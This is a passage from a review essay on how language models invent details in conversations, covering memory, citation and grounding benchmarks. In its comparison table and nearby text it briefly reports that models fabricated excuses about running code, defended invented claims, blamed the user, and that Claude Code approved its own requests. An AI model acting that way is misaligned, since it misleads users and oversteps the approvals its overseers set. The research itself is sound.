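The 327 unsupported answers are the true fabrications, because the history contains nothing the model could have misheard or misplaced. In one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash reported three sessions with kitchen noises and three quiet ones, when the actual sounds were an engine and a hen. By contrast, when Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the wrong location for a storage box, it was repeating a real remark from another session. The unsupported class may include a few answers that aren't inventions, because it also includes any answer that fits no other class.

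Unsupported answers made up 6.9% of the ten models' 4,740 attempts at these questions. Among wrong answers about background sounds, 37% were unsupported, compared with 8% for speakers and 5% for ways of speaking.

Models invented answers least often when asked what a person had said in a session they had to identify by a voice or sound. Only 9 of the 499 wrong answers to these questions were unsupported, while 387 attached real content to the wrong place. These models therefore seem much more likely to misplace a remark than to make one up, though the decoys make misplacing easy and the researchers didn't trace errors on questions that depend only on words.

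VoxMem also includes 130 questions for which the researchers removed the necessary evidence, so the right response is to abstain. Unlike most of the tests with missing images, it has answerable questions too. On the longest histories, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 67.7% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 12.0% of the answerable ones correctly. Audio-Flamingo-Next declined 3.1% and answered 20.6% correctly. Across the ten models, the two scores were almost unrelated. A model can therefore do well on abstention because it can't use the evidence even when it is there.

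Longer histories made recall worse. The researchers kept each question and its evidence the same but added more sessions around them. The ten models' average accuracy fell from 30.6% with the shortest histories to 21.0% with the longest.

### Mistakes that get saved

The memory system behind an assistant's saved notes extracts facts from each conversation, updates the notes when something changes, and retrieves the relevant ones later. A wrong final answer could come from an error at any of these stages.

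Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, built a benchmark that checks the stages separately. It has about 15,000 facts that a system should save and about 3,500 questions, and the conversations average at least 1,500 turns per user. The researchers annotated what a system should save or change after each session, so they can compare its notes with the correct ones before anyone asks a question. They illustrate the errors with these examples:

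| Stage | What the user says | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | They used to dislike parrots but are now fascinated by them | It saves that the user dislikes parrots |
| Extraction | Their friends are Linda and Joseph, after the assistant called them Linda and Mark | It saves Mark |
| Updating | Their health has worsened to "Poor" | It keeps an earlier change to "Good" |
| Answering | They are now a Senior Researcher | It answers that they are a Lead Research Scientist |

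In the most relevant case, the assistant used the wrong name, Mark, and the user gave the right one without drawing attention to the correction. The system then saved the wrong name as a fact about the user. In a later session, the assistant could mention Mark, and the saved record would appear to support it.

Chen and colleagues found that existing memory systems produced and accumulated hallucinations mostly during extraction and updating, and that these errors then spread to the answers. A test that scored only the answers would have detected errors but not shown where they began.

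More recent results on the same benchmark show that missing notes are a problem as well as false ones. *MemReader* (2026) reports that Zep, a commercial memory system, made 47.3% of the required updates correctly, missed 52.3%, and wrote a false update in only 0.4% of cases. But 21.9% of its answers to questions were hallucinations. Perhaps it often answered from old notes that it should have replaced, though these averages don't link particular answers to particular notes.

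The larger of MemReader's own models made 94.6% of the updates correctly, so systems can do this stage much better than Zep did. But a different system, MemOS, had the lowest hallucination rate in its answers. Accurate notes help, but the model that reads them can still answer incorrectly.

### When users object

It may be a minor annoyance when a chatbot gets the name of a user's friend wrong, but it matters more when the user is talking about their mental health and the chatbot gets their experiences wrong.

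In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) studied conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. They aimed to train language models to play realistic users, so that developers could find a chatbot's faults before real people did. They defined more than 35 kinds of problem to compare simulated conversations with real ones.

One of these, "Chatbot hallucinates", covers a chatbot inventing or misremembering a user's experiences, feelings or history, but only if the user explicitly corrects it or objects. Zhu and colleagues place it under user confusion. They have a separate category for chatbots that claim human experiences of their own, such as GPT2's career in photography.

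Requiring the user to object makes the label more reliable, since users know their own lives best. But it leaves out users who noticed the mistake and let it pass, like Bob with the glass of Perrier. It also leaves out those who started to doubt their own memory, which could be the more harmful outcome in this setting.

Zhu and colleagues don't give a separate rate for these objections. In a test with real users, three existing versions of the chatbot had a problem of any kind in 1.5% to 2.7% of their messages, so the measured rate for this problem alone must be lower. The measurements are also rough. GPT-5 labelled the problems, and a human annotator who reviewed its work on 100 sessions agreed with only 45.2% of the problems it had flagged. GPT-5 also missed 14.3% of the problems that the annotator found.

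The study also found that, without special training, models such as GPT-4o simulating users disagreed with the chatbot much less often than real users did. Training on real conversations brought the simulated users much closer to the real ones. A test that relies on a model without such training to object to inventions will therefore probably miss many that a person would have challenged.

### Summaries and clinical notes

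When a model summarises a conversation, it can report things that nobody said, even though the entire conversation is in its context and it doesn't have to remember anything.

In 2024, Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton studied summaries of conversations by GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*. The summaries often included claims that the conversation made plausible but didn't directly support. The researchers called this "circumstantial inference" and found it less common in older summarisation models.

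For example, if the user who is travelling to Leeds also asks how to keep a shirt from creasing, a summary might state that they are going there on business. That is a reasonable guess, much like Clark's inference from a room to its chandeliers. But the summary presents it as part of the conversation, and someone who reads only the summary can't tell that it was a guess.

These guesses can do harm in medicine, where language models now draft notes from recordings of consultations. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from such notes for *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025). They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

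A rate per sentence can make the problem look smaller than it is for a patient. If a note has 30 sentences and each has an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that the note contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

The real share of affected notes would be lower if hallucinations tended to occur in the same notes. Asgari and colleagues reduced serious errors by changing the instructions and the steps the software followed, so the average over all their experiments doesn't describe their best system.

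A clinical note also outlasts the conversation. The next doctor will probably read the note rather than the transcript, and may ask the patient about a symptom the patient never mentioned.

### How an invention becomes a topic

The same thing can happen within a single conversation. The meeting with Dana from the first section could develop like this:

1. The assistant tells the user to print the slides for "your meeting with Dana".
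2. The user ignores this and asks which shoes to bring. The assistant recommends smart ones, in case "she" suggests going out for lunch. The pronoun is easy to understand, because the first reply introduced someone it can refer to.
3. The user asks where to have lunch. The assistant suggests somewhere near "her office", which a reader can infer from the meeting.
4. The user asks for a plan for the day. The assistant schedules the meeting for eleven and lunch with Dana for half past twelve.
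5. The memory system saves a note that the user has a colleague called Dana in Leeds. A week later, the assistant asks how the meeting went.

Dana became a discourse referent in the first step, but she isn't common ground because the user never accepted that she exists. Since each reply treats her as familiar and the user hasn't objected, the conversation increasingly looks as if the user had accepted it.

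If a checker accepted anything already mentioned, its measured fabrication rate would fall even as the invention grew. The working test from the first section avoids this problem, but after the fifth step, anyone applying it would need to know where the saved note came from.

The user can also reinforce the invention by accident. If they ask how to get to Dana's office, Dana then appears in the user's messages too. Someone who sees only the end of the conversation would have no reason to doubt that she exists.

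By 2024, researchers had begun to label errors across whole dialogues. *DiaHalu*, a benchmark of 1,103 text dialogues from that year, sorts hallucinations into false facts, incoherence, irrelevance, overreliance and faulty reasoning. Overreliance, or trusting a mistaken context too much, comes closest to snowballing. But a label on a finished dialogue can't show that an earlier mistake caused a later one, and the same is true of FADE's "history corrupted" errors.

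### Citations that come back

Citations make it easier to follow an invention through a conversation, because a made-up paper has a title that a program can search for. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, used them in a benchmark with 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming. Each conversation works as follows:

1. The model answers the opening question and has to cite sources for its factual claims.
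2. Another language model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question. This happens twice, so the tested model gives three answers.
3. A checking program breaks the answers into individual claims, searches the web and reads the cited sources, including PDFs.
4. The program decides whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

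Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the program checks them for made-up software packages and functions instead, and evaluates each answer as a whole.

The two checks in the fourth step measure different errors. A citation to a paper that doesn't exist is a fabricated reference, while a citation to a real paper that doesn't contain the claim is an unsupported statement about something real. The last two columns of this table report these errors separately for the research questions, and the second column gives the average hallucination rate across all four subjects.

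| Model | All subjects | Bad reference (research) | Unsupported content (research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed most of the bad references but much less of the unsupported content. The headline rate of 60% for Opus 4.5 without search therefore overstates how often it made up a source. Even the "bad reference" column includes real papers with incorrect details. The questions were also deliberately hard, and both companies have released much stronger models since.

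Fan and colleagues measured persistence by checking how many wrong references from the first answer appeared again later. Depending on the model and subject, 3% to 20% did. The researchers think the models were relying on their own earlier mistakes, which were still in the context.

In at least some cases, a model probably repeats an invented citation because the citation appeared in its earlier answer, but repetition alone doesn't prove this. A model that associates a topic with a made-up title might produce that title again even if someone had deleted it from the conversation. To find out, a researcher could replace the wrong citation in the first answer with a correct one, then ask the same follow-up question. If the made-up title still came back, the earlier answer wasn't the cause.

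The other 80% to 97% may still have done harm. A follow-up question may not need the same source, and a later answer can build on a false claim without repeating its citation.

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns for the subjects that needed citations, which fits snowballing, but fell for programming. Fan and colleagues explain that programming conversations tend to start with a broad request and narrow to a specific function, which leaves less room for invention. Similar reasoning could partly explain the rise in the other subjects, if later questions about law or medicine required more obscure details. A change in the rate from turn to turn therefore reflects the questions as well as the earlier conversation.

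In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about artworks and papers that were obscure or made up. Models were more likely to abstain on the made-up ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure work leaves some traces in the training data, enough to lead a model to guess, while a made-up one leaves none. So a model can often detect an invented title from the user and still invent titles in its own answers.

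### A false object planted by the user

The invention can also start with the user. In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user asks about something that isn't in a picture and then keeps talking as if it were there. Their benchmark has 4,992 six-question conversations about real images, and they used 2,000 of them for testing. The examples below are made up for a photo of a dog on a lawn.

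| Turn | What the question does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about something visible | What animal is this? |
| 2 | Asks for a detail or position | What colour is its collar? |
| 3 | Presupposes an object that isn't there | Why is the cat running? |
| 4 | Refers to the false object with a pronoun | What is it running from? |
| 5 | Asks for reasoning based on the false object | Since it is scared, what will the dog do? |
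| 6 | Asks the model to look again | Look closely at the image again. Which animals can you see? |

The third question presupposes that there is a cat without asserting it, as "my sister" presupposes a sister in Stalnaker's example. A model that explains why the cat is running has accommodated that presupposition. The right response is to point out that there is no cat. The fourth question is harder to challenge because "it" contains no description that the model can compare with the photo. The model has to work out from the earlier conversation what "it" refers to, then check whether that thing exists.

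GPT-5 judged whether each answer had the same meaning as the correct one. This table shows the accuracy of five of the eleven models. The last column gives the share of conversations in which the model answered turns 3, 4 and 5 correctly.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Turns 3–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 65.6% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 64.0% | 62.6% | 78.3% | 41.7% |
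| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1% | 37.5% | 61.3% | 59.5% | 65.2% | 76.4% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 39.0% | 46.7% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 77.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 35.0% | 51.0% | 24.3% | 10.6% | 74.4% | 3.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4% | 31.6% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 33.1% | 0.0% |

LLaVA, an early open model, accepted the false object almost every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the third question correctly about half the time, but the fifth only 10.6% of the time. It must often have rejected the object when the user named it and accepted it later. GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 showed no comparable drop, so the pronouns don't mislead every model.

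Nearly all the models recovered when the user told them to look again. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models still had the information from the image, but that the misleading conversation had suppressed it. The recovery shows that the models could still use the image, but it is less clear how much of the earlier decline came from the conversation, because the user asks a different kind of question in each turn.

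Accuracy dropped sharply at the second turn, before the user had asked about the planted object. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to interference from the conversation so far, but questions about details and positions may be harder anyway. When they removed one of the first two turns, the whole pattern moved earlier. That rules out an effect of the turn number itself, but the kinds of question moved earlier too, so they could still explain the pattern. A cleaner test would be to ask the model the same question after an accurate conversation and after a misleading one.

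MM-Snowball and HALLUHARD also measure different kinds of persistence. In MM-Snowball, the user introduces the false object and keeps mentioning it, so a model that accepts it may be deferring to the user. In HALLUHARD, the model itself is the only source of the made-up citation. A model could learn to check its users' assumptions and still rely on its own earlier answers.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to correct the problem without retraining the models. Part of their method compares what a model would write next in three situations: with the image and the whole conversation, with the image and only the current question, and with only the current question. If the image makes a large difference between the last two, the method gives the conversation less weight:

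final scores = (1 − α) × scores with the conversation + α × scores without it

Here, α is a number between 0 and 1 that increases with the difference the image makes. The other part of the method feeds information from the image back into the model when its prediction of the next word is uncertain.

Accuracy on the fifth turn rose only from 3.15% to 3.50% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.50% to 0.65% for LLaVA. This may be partly because the model can't just ignore the earlier conversation, since a question like "What is it running from?" makes little sense without it. The unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 46.9% on the sixth turn, when the user asked it to look again, but a user would have to suspect a mistake before asking.

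## Whether models check what is shared before relying on it

The assistant in the bus example could have checked with the user about the meeting. Researchers have counted how often models check with the user in this way, and have tested what happens when models make assumptions instead.

### Counting questions and acknowledgements

Shaikh and colleagues made the first of these counts on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so its numbers are now history, but later work still uses the method. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked for three grounding acts:

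| Act | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Checks what an earlier message meant | A student says she leads her class, and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" |
| Follow-up | Asks for more about something already understood | "Are you happy about the new position?" |
| Acknowledgement | Shows understanding and does nothing else | "I see" |

The two kinds of question can be hard to tell apart. One test is to put "OK" in front. "OK, are you happy about the new position?" sounds natural, but "OK, do you mean a head girl?" is awkward, so the second is probably a clarification.

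The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections. In each conversation, one person had an expert role, as an emotional supporter, an English teacher or someone asking for charity donations. For every message the expert wrote, GPT-3.5 received the conversation up to that point and wrote its own version. GPT-4 then labelled the acts in both versions. The comparison is fair because the person and the model were replying to the same conversation.

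On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act, but the gap varied a lot. This table shows the share of messages that contained each act in two of the collections.

| Act | Support, people | Support, GPT-3.5 | Lessons, people | Lessons, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.9% | 10.8% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% | 16.6% | 5.7% |
| Clarification | 3.1% | 0% | 3.8% | 0.6% |

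A model could get a high rate by asking a question in every message, which would annoy people, so the researchers also measured whether the model used each act in the same places as the person. They used kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. For follow-ups in the support conversations, kappa was 0.12, but two people doing the same task reached only 0.36, so there is often no single right moment to ask.

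Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised follow-ups to 42.3% of its support messages, well above the human rate, but raised kappa only to 0.26. The model still asked for clarification rarely, and in the wrong places.

To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages. It first learned to imitate example conversations, which had no measurable effect on its agreement with people. It then went through preference training, where it learned to write the kind of answer that a dataset marked as the better of two. Agreement fell for all three acts as this second stage went on. A likely reason is that 18.4% of the dataset's rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones.

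The effect of preference training on grounding acts, such as asking and acknowledging, varies between models, however. The preference-trained Mistral acknowledged things more often than the version before it, but its timing was less like people's. In a separate set of Llama models, grounding acts became 7% to 12% rarer on average after preference training.

### What happens in real chats

The 2023 conversations were between people, with a model filling in for one of them. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied real chats with models, taken from Microsoft's Bing Chat and a public collection called WildChat. They compared these with MultiWOZ, the booking conversations in which a person plays the assistant. They labelled signs of trouble, such as a user correcting the assistant, and replies that go well beyond the request.

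They report that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify, but the humans in this comparison were the models' own users, who clarified in 6% of their messages, compared with 2% for the models. In MultiWOZ, a set of booking dialogues, the human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their messages. Bookings may need less clarification than open-ended chats, but the threefold difference alone is poor evidence that models clarify less than a person would in the same job.

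Other differences are clearer. The models gave users more than they had reasonably asked for in 45% of replies, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users corrected the models in 18% of their messages and the human assistants in 3%. The models seem to cover several possible meanings in one long answer and leave users to object.

Misunderstandings also tended to recur within a conversation. In WildChat, about 12% of users' first messages showed signs of a misunderstanding, such as a repeat of an earlier request, but the figure was 30% for messages that came right after one with such signs. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, or some requests may be difficult throughout.

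From WildChat, the researchers built a benchmark called Rifts, which has 1,740 opening messages. They trained a program to predict, from the opening message alone, what the user would do after the reply. The prediction determines what a model should do:

| The user is likely to | The model should | Example of an opening message |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more | Ask a follow-up question | A request to name a technical blog |
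| Correct the reply | Ask for clarification | "I need to remove a heart" |
| Ask what the reply means | Ask for clarification | "What causes tailbone pain?" |
| Do none of these | Answer | A request to convert one type of data in a program to another |

The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23.2%, while choosing at random between the three responses would score 33%. The models nearly always answered, so they scored 96.1% on messages that needed only an answer but took the right initiative on just 2.2% of the others. If the four groups were equally large, a program that never asked anything would score 25%.

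Some of those answers may not have been mistakes. Many people who ask what causes tailbone pain want a list of causes, and a question would irritate them. The benchmark also depends on a program that predicts users' behaviour only somewhat better than chance, though the researchers kept only messages for which its prediction had been right. When they used a similar program to signal when Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, should ask a question, the model's score rose to 54.5%. Some of that gain probably came from the overlap between the program that gave the hints and the one that chose the test messages.

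### Answering before the user has finished

Rifts doesn't show whether the models' answers were good. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured this using tasks with known answers, with a simulated user revealing each task bit by bit.

In one of their examples, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages explain that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will say three hours. It should then change its answer to five hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour.

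The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, maths and summaries. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces over several messages than when it came all at once. The models kept 95.1% of their performance when they received the same pieces as a list in a single message, so the wording does not explain the drop.

The models kept most of their ability. Each one tried each task ten times, and its best attempts were only 16% worse in the long conversations, but the gap between its good and bad attempts more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose a complete solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and still rely on that solution after the user had supplied the real details. Longer replies contained more assumptions, which could lead the model to confuse the user's requirements with ones from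 its own earlier replies.

Something similar happened with Dana. An assumption is harmless if the model labels it as one ("if he needs 50 snowballs..."), but if the model later treats it as the user's requirement, it has invented part of the request.

Newer models still have the problem, but its size depends heavily on the test. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward, and the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%. On Python programming tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

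Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, distinguished several ways a user's request can change during a conversation. A user might add a detail ("I'm vegan"), change one (from New York to Brooklyn), or switch tasks (from finding a restaurant to booking it). This table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy when each type of change happened twice.

| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
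|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the whole task at once | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Adds details | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Changes details | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Switches tasks | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| Does all three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Added details alone lowered GPT-5.5's scores only slightly, except in web research. Each test has only 50 to 200 questions, so small differences may be due to chance, which would explain why changing details seems to help with software repair. These conversations were short, with just two added details, whereas Laban's original test revealed every piece separately.

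Task switches caused more problems than added details, and one reason seems to be that models lose track of the request. When Tack and colleagues asked the older GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two added details but only 82% after two switches.

A third test added a search step before each reply. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran ten models on factual questions that need several pieces of evidence. Scores fell by 11.7% on average when users revealed the question gradually. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best of the ten, lost 5.4 points out of 100, but Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7, so a large drop isn't inevitable.

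Some of that loss comes from the search finding worse documents, not from assumptions. With four of the seven search methods, rewording the question as separate clues was enough to account for the whole drop. But when the search found everything necessary in both versions, the gradual conversations still scored 11.6 points lower.

### When the user gets it wrong

In all these tests, the user's final request is sound. But a user can also take something false for granted. This reverses the roles in a fabricated reference, because the model is now the listener and has to decide whether to accommodate the false premise or object to it.

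In its report on Opus 4.8, Anthropic tests this by asking about the same made-up thing in two ways. Leeds has no underground railway, so a pair of questions might be:

- **Direct:** "Does Leeds have an underground railway?"
- **Indirect:** "Which underground line in Leeds is the busiest?"

The model passes only if it rejects the premise both times. If it answers "no" to the first question and then names a line, it evidently had the knowledge to object and went along with the user anyway. Anthropic counts this as dishonest. It could also be a grounding failure like those in conversations about images, where a model rejects a planted object at first and accepts it later.

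Opus 4.8 had the highest score of the Claude models in the comparison, ahead of Mythos Preview. Anthropic shows the rates only in a chart, so the ranking is more useful than any exact percentage. A model that always objects would get full marks on this test, as it would on the tests with missing images.

A second test gives the model a science or maths problem along with a wrong answer from the user, who either suggests it or presses the model to accept it. Opus 4.8 did better than earlier Opus and Sonnet models but worse than Mythos Preview. This ranking differs from the first test's, perhaps because the second test requires the model to solve the problem before it can identify the user's error.

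Both tests use a single message, but users can keep pushing. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) looked at medical conversations in which the user suggests one wrong answer after another. Larger models were good at sticking to a correct answer, but much worse at continuing to say that none of the suggestions was right. Unlike a model defending a correct answer, a model that abstains has no answer of its own to offer in place of the user's next suggestion, so it may accept that suggestion.

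### Learning whom to ask

People ask more questions of someone who tends to leave out important details. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether models do this too, with a game where the model builds structures from coloured blocks.

Two partners, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, each give the model 20 instructions. Twelve of each partner's instructions leave out a colour or a number, as in "Stack three green blocks, then build a yellow stack to the right." The natural inference is that the yellow stack should also have three blocks. This kind of inference is always right with Pia but wrong in eight of the twelve cases with Lisa. After each instruction, the model finds out what the partner wanted.

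In the first experiment, the models couldn't ask questions but rated their confidence from 1 to 4. When the instructions were complete, their ratings were equal for both partners. When the instructions were incomplete, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 0.28 points lower, and Claude Opus 4.5's were only 0.1 points lower. The difference was larger for people than for any of the models.

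In the second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. The last column of this table estimates the total score from the average accuracy and number of questions. The bottom three rows show what simple strategies would score if the player made no other mistakes.

| Player | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct | Points |
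|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Never ask, always infer | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Ask whenever something is missing | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Ask only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

GPT-5.1 adjusted its confidence the most but then asked Lisa nothing. Gemini asked both partners about almost every gap. It got more structures right than GPT-5.1 but would have finished with fewer points, because it lost so many by asking for answers it could have inferred. None of the three models beat the strategy of never asking. The best strategy in the table is slightly unrealistic, though, since a player needs a few rounds to learn what Lisa is like.

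The human comparison is less direct. People played the version with confidence ratings, and half of them typed at least one question, although nobody answered. These 40 people asked about 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. Asking had no penalty but also no benefit, so these rates can't show how well people would have played for points. Still, people questioned Lisa, the less reliable partner, more often than Pia, while the models did so only slightly more often.

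When asked afterwards, the models described Pia's instructions as easier to follow and claimed that Lisa left things out more often, although both left out the same amount. The models had detected that something was wrong with Lisa but had not worked out that their own inferences kept failing.

### What a question costs

One could object that this research asks too much of models. Conversation works because people don't check everything. A user asking about a bus to Leeds doesn't need the assistant to confirm that it will have a driver, and Lewis's accommodation exists because speakers constantly rely on things they haven't established. Human assistants in MultiWOZ also rarely asked for clarification. Questions take up the user's time and, as Shaikh and colleagues point out in both studies, can lead people to reveal private information that the task doesn't need.

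The objection is right about constant checking, and Gemini's score in the block game illustrates it. But it doesn't follow that a model should never ask. A question is worth its cost when:

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question

In the game, a right guess wins 10 points, a wrong guess loses 10, and asking a question deducts 5. Asking therefore gives a higher score on average when the chance of a wrong guess is above 25%. That chance is zero with Pia and about 67% with Lisa.

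Bila and colleagues chose those penalties and acknowledge that real ones vary. When they removed the penalty for asking in a pilot, the models asked about nearly every gap, so these models can evidently spot missing information and respond to the penalty. We have no comparable measurement of how many unnecessary questions a real user will tolerate to avoid one wrong answer. The rule still helps with clear cases. A coding agent about to publish an article should ask even if it is 95% sure the typos are intentional, because a question takes seconds and the mistake would be public. It then has to wait for the answer, which Claude Code didn't do when it approved its own requests.

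A model can also avoid assuming without asking a question. The user wanted to know what to pack, and the assistant could have answered well without mentioning a meeting. It could also have written "if you're going for work, take something smart", which covers the possibility without presenting it as a fact. Neither response requires another reply from the user. The complaint that questions are annoying is therefore a weak defence of most fabricated references, since the model usually has no need to mention the invented detail.

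Restating details can help when a model needs to keep track of many of them. When Laban and colleagues had the simulated user repeat everything in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it scored when given the whole task at once. In Tack and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to 75% when every turn included an accurate reminder of the current request, compared with 80% for a single message.

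Those reminders were correct because the researchers' software wrote them from the original task. The Decoder passes on the advice to have the model itself summarise the user's requests, then start a new chat from that summary. This is sensible when a conversation has gone wrong, but the user should read the summary first, because a model that has invented a requirement may list it as one of the user's requests.

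## What the cases share, where they differ and which explanations fit

An invented colleague, an invented X-ray and an invented message from the user may have different causes. This table compares twelve of the inventions. "Only a gap" means the context lacked something that would have been there if the claim were true.

| Case | What the model invented | Did the context contain evidence against it? | What happened after a correction | What exposed it |
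|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2's photography career | A personal history | No | Not tested | A comparison with the source text |
| Station names in booking forms | Part of the user's request | Yes, the user's own words | Not tested | A search of the conversation |
| Claudius's contact Sarah | A person and a conversation | No | It defended the claim | An employee's objection |
| Claudius's blazer | A body and clothes | Yes, instructions calling it a digital agent | It invented a meeting, then stopped | Employees' objections |
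| Jones Foods | Instructions | Only a gap | Not tested | The model's private reasoning |
| Missing images | What the image showed | Only a gap | Not tested | The researchers had withheld the image |
| Approval of the typos | A message from the user | Only a gap | It blamed the user, then fixed the typos | The user's objection |
| o3's laptop | Running code | Only a gap | It invented excuses | A search of many transcripts |
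| The hidden attack | Text in a file | Yes, a search that found nothing | It withdrew the claim, then made it again | Searches and the user's question |
| "Babysitting" | Continuous checks | Yes, a warning in its memory file | It admitted the fault, then repeated it | The user's repeated questions |
| HALLUHARD's citations | Papers | No | Not tested | A web search |
| MM-Snowball's planted objects | Details of an object the user made up | Yes, the photo | Most models recovered when told to look again | The researchers had planted the object |

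In four rows, nothing in the context supported the reference, and that absence should have been enough to show it was invented, because the context contains everything the model received. In three other rows, the context couldn't have shown whether the reference was real.

In seven of these cases, someone challenged the invention, and the only clean recoveries were in MM-Snowball. The table probably makes corrections look less effective than they are, because few users will write about a model that invents a meeting, apologises and moves on.

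In every row, the person or program that found the invention compared it with something outside the reply. Apart from the blazer, the replies were plausible. Any explanation therefore has to account for where the plausible detail came from and why the model didn't detect that the detail was unsupported.

### Training text outweighs the context

A model learns from its training text what usually appears in a medical note or a description of a photo. It may then write those usual details even when they don't match the context. Researchers study this by giving a model information that conflicts with what it has learned.

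Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven leading commercial models questions with a hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." Wrong hints rarely changed the models' answers, doing so for 0.6% to 5.9% of trivia questions, depending on the model, and for 3.1% to 11.8% of questions about common misconceptions. Across both kinds of question, wrong hints changed the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 24% of the time.

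A strong model therefore usually relies on what it has learned over a tentative hint, as it should. But this depends on how the context presents the information. The researchers also tested 105 questions with an answer in the system prompt, once a right one and once a wrong one. A note labelled as an answer key "for grading only" changed GPT-5's answer in 8 cases, while a neutrally worded note changed it in 86.

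Jones Foods is the best example of training text supplying the content of an invention. The booking models also relied partly on names they had memorised. Medical notes provide another example. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that two of three commercial note-writing programs recorded physical examinations after telephone consultations, rewriting what patients said about their health as examination findings. Notes usually have a section for such findings, which probably led the programs to fill it.

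But "outweighs" doesn't describe most of the cases in the table. When there is no image, the context has nothing to outweigh, and the model is filling a gap. The planted objects don't fit at all, because the models followed the user's latest words even though the photo contradicted them. The hidden attack also fits poorly, since the project's own instructions could have suggested the attack.

### Training rewards answers that look complete

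*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models invent answers for the same reason students guess in exams. The argument covers both stages of training.

In pretraining, a model can learn some facts well because they follow patterns, such as spelling. Others are arbitrary, such as a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid, and prove that, roughly:

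rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that, for arbitrary facts, a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no mistakes. A user's plans for Thursday normally don't appear in the training data at all, so pretraining can teach a model what such plans tend to look like but not what this user has planned.

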